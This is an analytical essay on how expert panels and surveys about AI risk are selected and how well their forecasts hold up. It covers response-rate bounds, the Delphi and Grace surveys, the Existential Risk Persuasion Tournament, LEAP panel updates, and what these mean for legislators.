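Who ends up on an expert panel depends on whom the researchers invite and who agrees to take part. For the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on another participant's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 of the 272 panellists came through a public sign-up form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them.

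If 20% of the people invited to a survey reply, and 90% of those support a licence, then 18% of everyone invited are known to support it. Total support among those invited could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who didn't reply opposes the licence, to 98%, if they all support it. The width of this range always equals the share who didn't reply, so it stays the same however the respondents answer.

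A higher response rate limits how much the people who didn't reply could change the result. In the 2023 survey of AI companies' practices, 51 of the 92 people invited replied, and 50 of them endorsed outside audits, for example. Support among all 92 was therefore between 54% and 99%, a majority even if everyone who didn't reply was opposed. In the 2026 survey of economists and others about AI's effects, only 3% of the experts invited finished, so the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful.

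These limits assume the worst case. A more realistic approach is to calculate how much a difference in response rates could have inflated support. If the population were evenly split, supporters would have to be nine times as likely to reply as everyone else to produce 90% support among respondents. If supporters were one and a half times as likely to reply, 90% support among respondents would mean true support of about 86%.

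There is some evidence of how large such differences are. Grace reports that about 15% of the roughly 20,000 AI researchers her team contacted in 2023 took part. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If opinions about a licence affected replies only as much as these characteristics did, the 90% figure would be a few points too high.

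Opinions could have a larger effect on who replies, especially when the invitation gives away the subject. Grace's team described its survey as being about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid respondents. She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since worry about AI was unlikely to be their reason for replying. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried people being more likely to reply, but weaker evidence about people who declined because they thought the subject silly. Grace knows of only a few such cases, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the last page.

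The Delphi study was more exposed to selection bias. Saeri and colleagues defined experts as people with knowledge of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. An engineer who has built AI systems for twenty years and seen little harm would barely fit that definition. Europe and North America supplied 79% of the panel. The paper has 188 authors, of whom five formed the core research team and many of the rest were panellists. Authorship is a fair reward for three rounds of apparently unpaid work, and it puts names to an otherwise anonymous study. But if panellists knew about it beforehand, it would have appealed most to people who wanted to publish on AI risk.

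The co-author list also shows how small this field is. It includes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of national security professionals, and Elie Alhajjar, who helped run RAND's panel on legal measures. When several studies of AI governance agree, some of the same people may have worked on them.

### Similar questions, different panels

Another way to measure selection effects is to ask similar questions of people chosen differently. Grace's 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Researchers at Harvard later asked the audience at a public event almost the same question, and the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

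| Who answered | Why they were asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | They had published at a leading AI conference or journal | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | They were going to the summit | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | They chose to attend | About 50% | 50.5% |

Selection can't explain the whole tenfold difference between the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also mentions slightly different wording, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so attendees could have counted other risks, such as nuclear war. But people who think the danger is negligible seldom lead organisations that try to reduce it, and the 59 were also the ones who agreed to have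 their answers published. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ in the same way. The summit's median attendee gave it a 50% chance by 2033. In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. The two definitions of AGI differ, but the summit's included physical jobs, which several attendees said made their forecasts later.

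*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that seems to contradict Grace's. It analyses answers collected from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the public debate gives extreme dangers too much prominence.

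The two teams have criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how much they differ. Grace objects that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6%. Both the 4% and the 7.6% are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited began the questionnaire and 4,260 were included in the final analysis.

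The findings are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% is also a narrow count, since O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, which got another 4%. The 87% includes people who think the risks and benefits are about equal, so not everyone in that group is enthusiastic. No single concern represents the field, since even the most common one, malicious use, got only 11%.

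The choice of experts seems to affect broad judgments about policy less than it affects probability estimates. The foreign policy experts in Brandt and Segal's report and the European panel in the 2024 Policy Delphi both expected governments to fall behind AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. These three groups have different jobs and largely different employers. But they agree only on the direction of policy, and that sort of agreement is easy to find in surveys.

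### How fast answers age

LEAP is the best source on whether experts repeat themselves, because it can put an old question to the same people. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists divided their probability among the levels. Nine months later they did it again, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average levels:

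| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The average forecast rose slightly in all three groups over the nine months, but individual forecasts changed more. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, so the changes largely cancelled out. One level is more than the gap between the average expert and the average member of the public. Some of these participants had probably changed their minds, and others may have forgotten their first answer. Either way, a panel's average is safer to quote after nine months than any one member's opinion.

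The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters changed their views. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of argument had hardly changed the views of the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The question and the participants were different, but nine months of news may change minds more than eight weeks of argument. The comparison covers only the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys, out of about 400 who joined, and the views of those who left may have changed differently.

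Forecasts of specific abilities go out of date much faster. The same spring survey asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days.

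AI researchers' forecasts don't change at a steady rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061, in a 2016 survey by Grace's team, to 2047 in 2023. The 2022 survey still gave 2060, so nearly all of the shift came between the last two surveys, which is also when ChatGPT appeared. (Each survey had new respondents, and the 2023 one drew on six publication venues instead of two.) A legislator judging whether a survey is out of date should therefore consider what has happened since it closed, as well as its date.

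None of the surveys of support for AI policies described earlier was repeated with the same people. The 2023 list of fifty practices is still a common reference, but the 51 experts who rated it had never seen an AI agent do a day's programming. Their support for pausing development may have risen or fallen since then. Answering the same questionnaire again would take each of them about 11 minutes.

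### Testing forecasts against events

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in four stages from June to October 2022, tested whether experts are right about AI. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the end of the century. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They hoped that the superforecasters and experts would persuade each other, or that the short-run questions would at least show whom to believe on the long-run ones.

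*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and that extensive debate hardly brought the two estimates closer. In 2022 there was a reasonable argument for trusting the lower estimate, because superforecasters had earned their title by making accurate forecasts and the AI experts had no such record.

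By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
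| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, the experts gave the four results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column exaggerates this difference, giving all four results together a chance of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Multiplying assumes the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one event counted four times.

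Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups also made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Adjusting expert forecasts on the assumption that technology always arrives sooner than the panel expects would have made these forecasts worse.

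Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The group's median did much better than the typical individual, by about one standard deviation. That is a good reason to ask eighty people instead of four witnesses, as long as their errors differ, but when nearly everyone underestimates AI, the median does too.

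Short-run accuracy has not so far helped to identify which long-run view is right. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and found no relation to how high they put the risk of extinction or other catastrophes. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmark results are only a weak reason to discount their 0.38% estimate, because many sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed about what would follow. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

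### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so forecasters might have learned since then. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that nearly all of them underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

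Todd, who is on the LEAP panel and had publicly argued that AGI might come by 2030, includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. The researchers' worst forecast was also in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

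He chose which forecasts to review rather than sampling them at random, and several depend on the same trend, so, as in the tournament, one error can appear many times. Forecasters also did better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI also counted the forecast of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as fairly close, but it later revised the actual score from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the forecast was nearly 13 points too low.

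Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario they had helped write and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace it described. Their preliminary figure for July 2026 was 75%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because almost all the others underestimated progress by a larger margin.

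In this period, people predicted AI's economic effects much better than its capabilities. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### Scoring advice

Policy advice is rarely tested against events. Events can test only the predictions behind an expert's support for a policy, and usually only half of those. Suppose an expert expects two serious accidents in five years if a licensing law passes and six if it doesn't. If the law passes and two accidents happen, the first prediction was right, but nobody can observe how many would have happened without the law. The case for the law depends on the difference between the two numbers, so it can't be checked.

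Asking about many countries would help. The professor could forecast the number of accidents in each of ten countries, with and without a licence. If three of them introduce the licence, researchers can score the forecasts that assumed a licence in those three and the forecasts that assumed none in the other seven. An expert who did badly on both sets would deserve less attention at the next hearing. The scores still wouldn't prove that the licence works, since the three countries may have introduced it because they were already having accidents.

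Forecasts by AI systems could make this cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, for far less than the thousands of dollars and weeks of work that a team of superforecasters needs. But his list of what remains to be tested begins with whether they can make conditional forecasts, the kind a legislator needs.

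The record so far gives legislators a reason to distrust dates more than other parts of expert advice. If a panel agrees that a model able to help make biological weapons should face outside testing, and expects such a model by 2032, the agreement could hold even if the forecast is wrong by five years. A law that takes effect when a model passes a stated test would still work then, unlike one that takes effect in 2032. This assumes that the experts would want the same rule if AI advanced faster than they expected. There is little evidence either way, because the economists' survey did not measure support under each scenario.

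### What a biased panel can still show

Some conclusions hold however a panel was selected. Every version of Grace's extinction question had a median of at least 5%, so more than 1,300 published AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more. That would be true even if all 17,000 or so who didn't reply thought the risk was zero. Grace's main defence of the survey is that it disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about such things, and far fewer than 1,300 people would be enough to disprove that.

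A biased panel can also show which options no camp opposes, if it includes every camp. None of the roughly 25 company employees in the 2023 survey of practices opposed assessing a model's risks before release. If 11% of all company staff had opposed it, a random sample of 25 would include no opponents only about one time in 20. This is only a rough guide, because the 25 were not chosen at random. The same reasoning doesn't work for the European panel's rejection of industry self-regulation, because its second round had only one respondent from industry.

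Knowing which way a panel leans also helps, because an answer that goes against the lean is harder to blame on how the panel was selected. The 59 leaders at the summit were there because they worry about existential risk. Asked where their community should put more of its resources, they were slightly against spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), while 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some may have thought the first problem already had enough money, but the answer can't be explained by a panel that always asks for more work on rogue AI.

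A legislator who sets these studies aside will still rely on the opinions of whoever testified, called the office or was quoted in that morning's news. Grace similarly argues that although forecasts aren't very reliable, policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future", and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be advising the government. A committee can't calculate even limits as wide as 18% and 98% for its own witnesses, because it has no record of who else it might have called or what they would have said.
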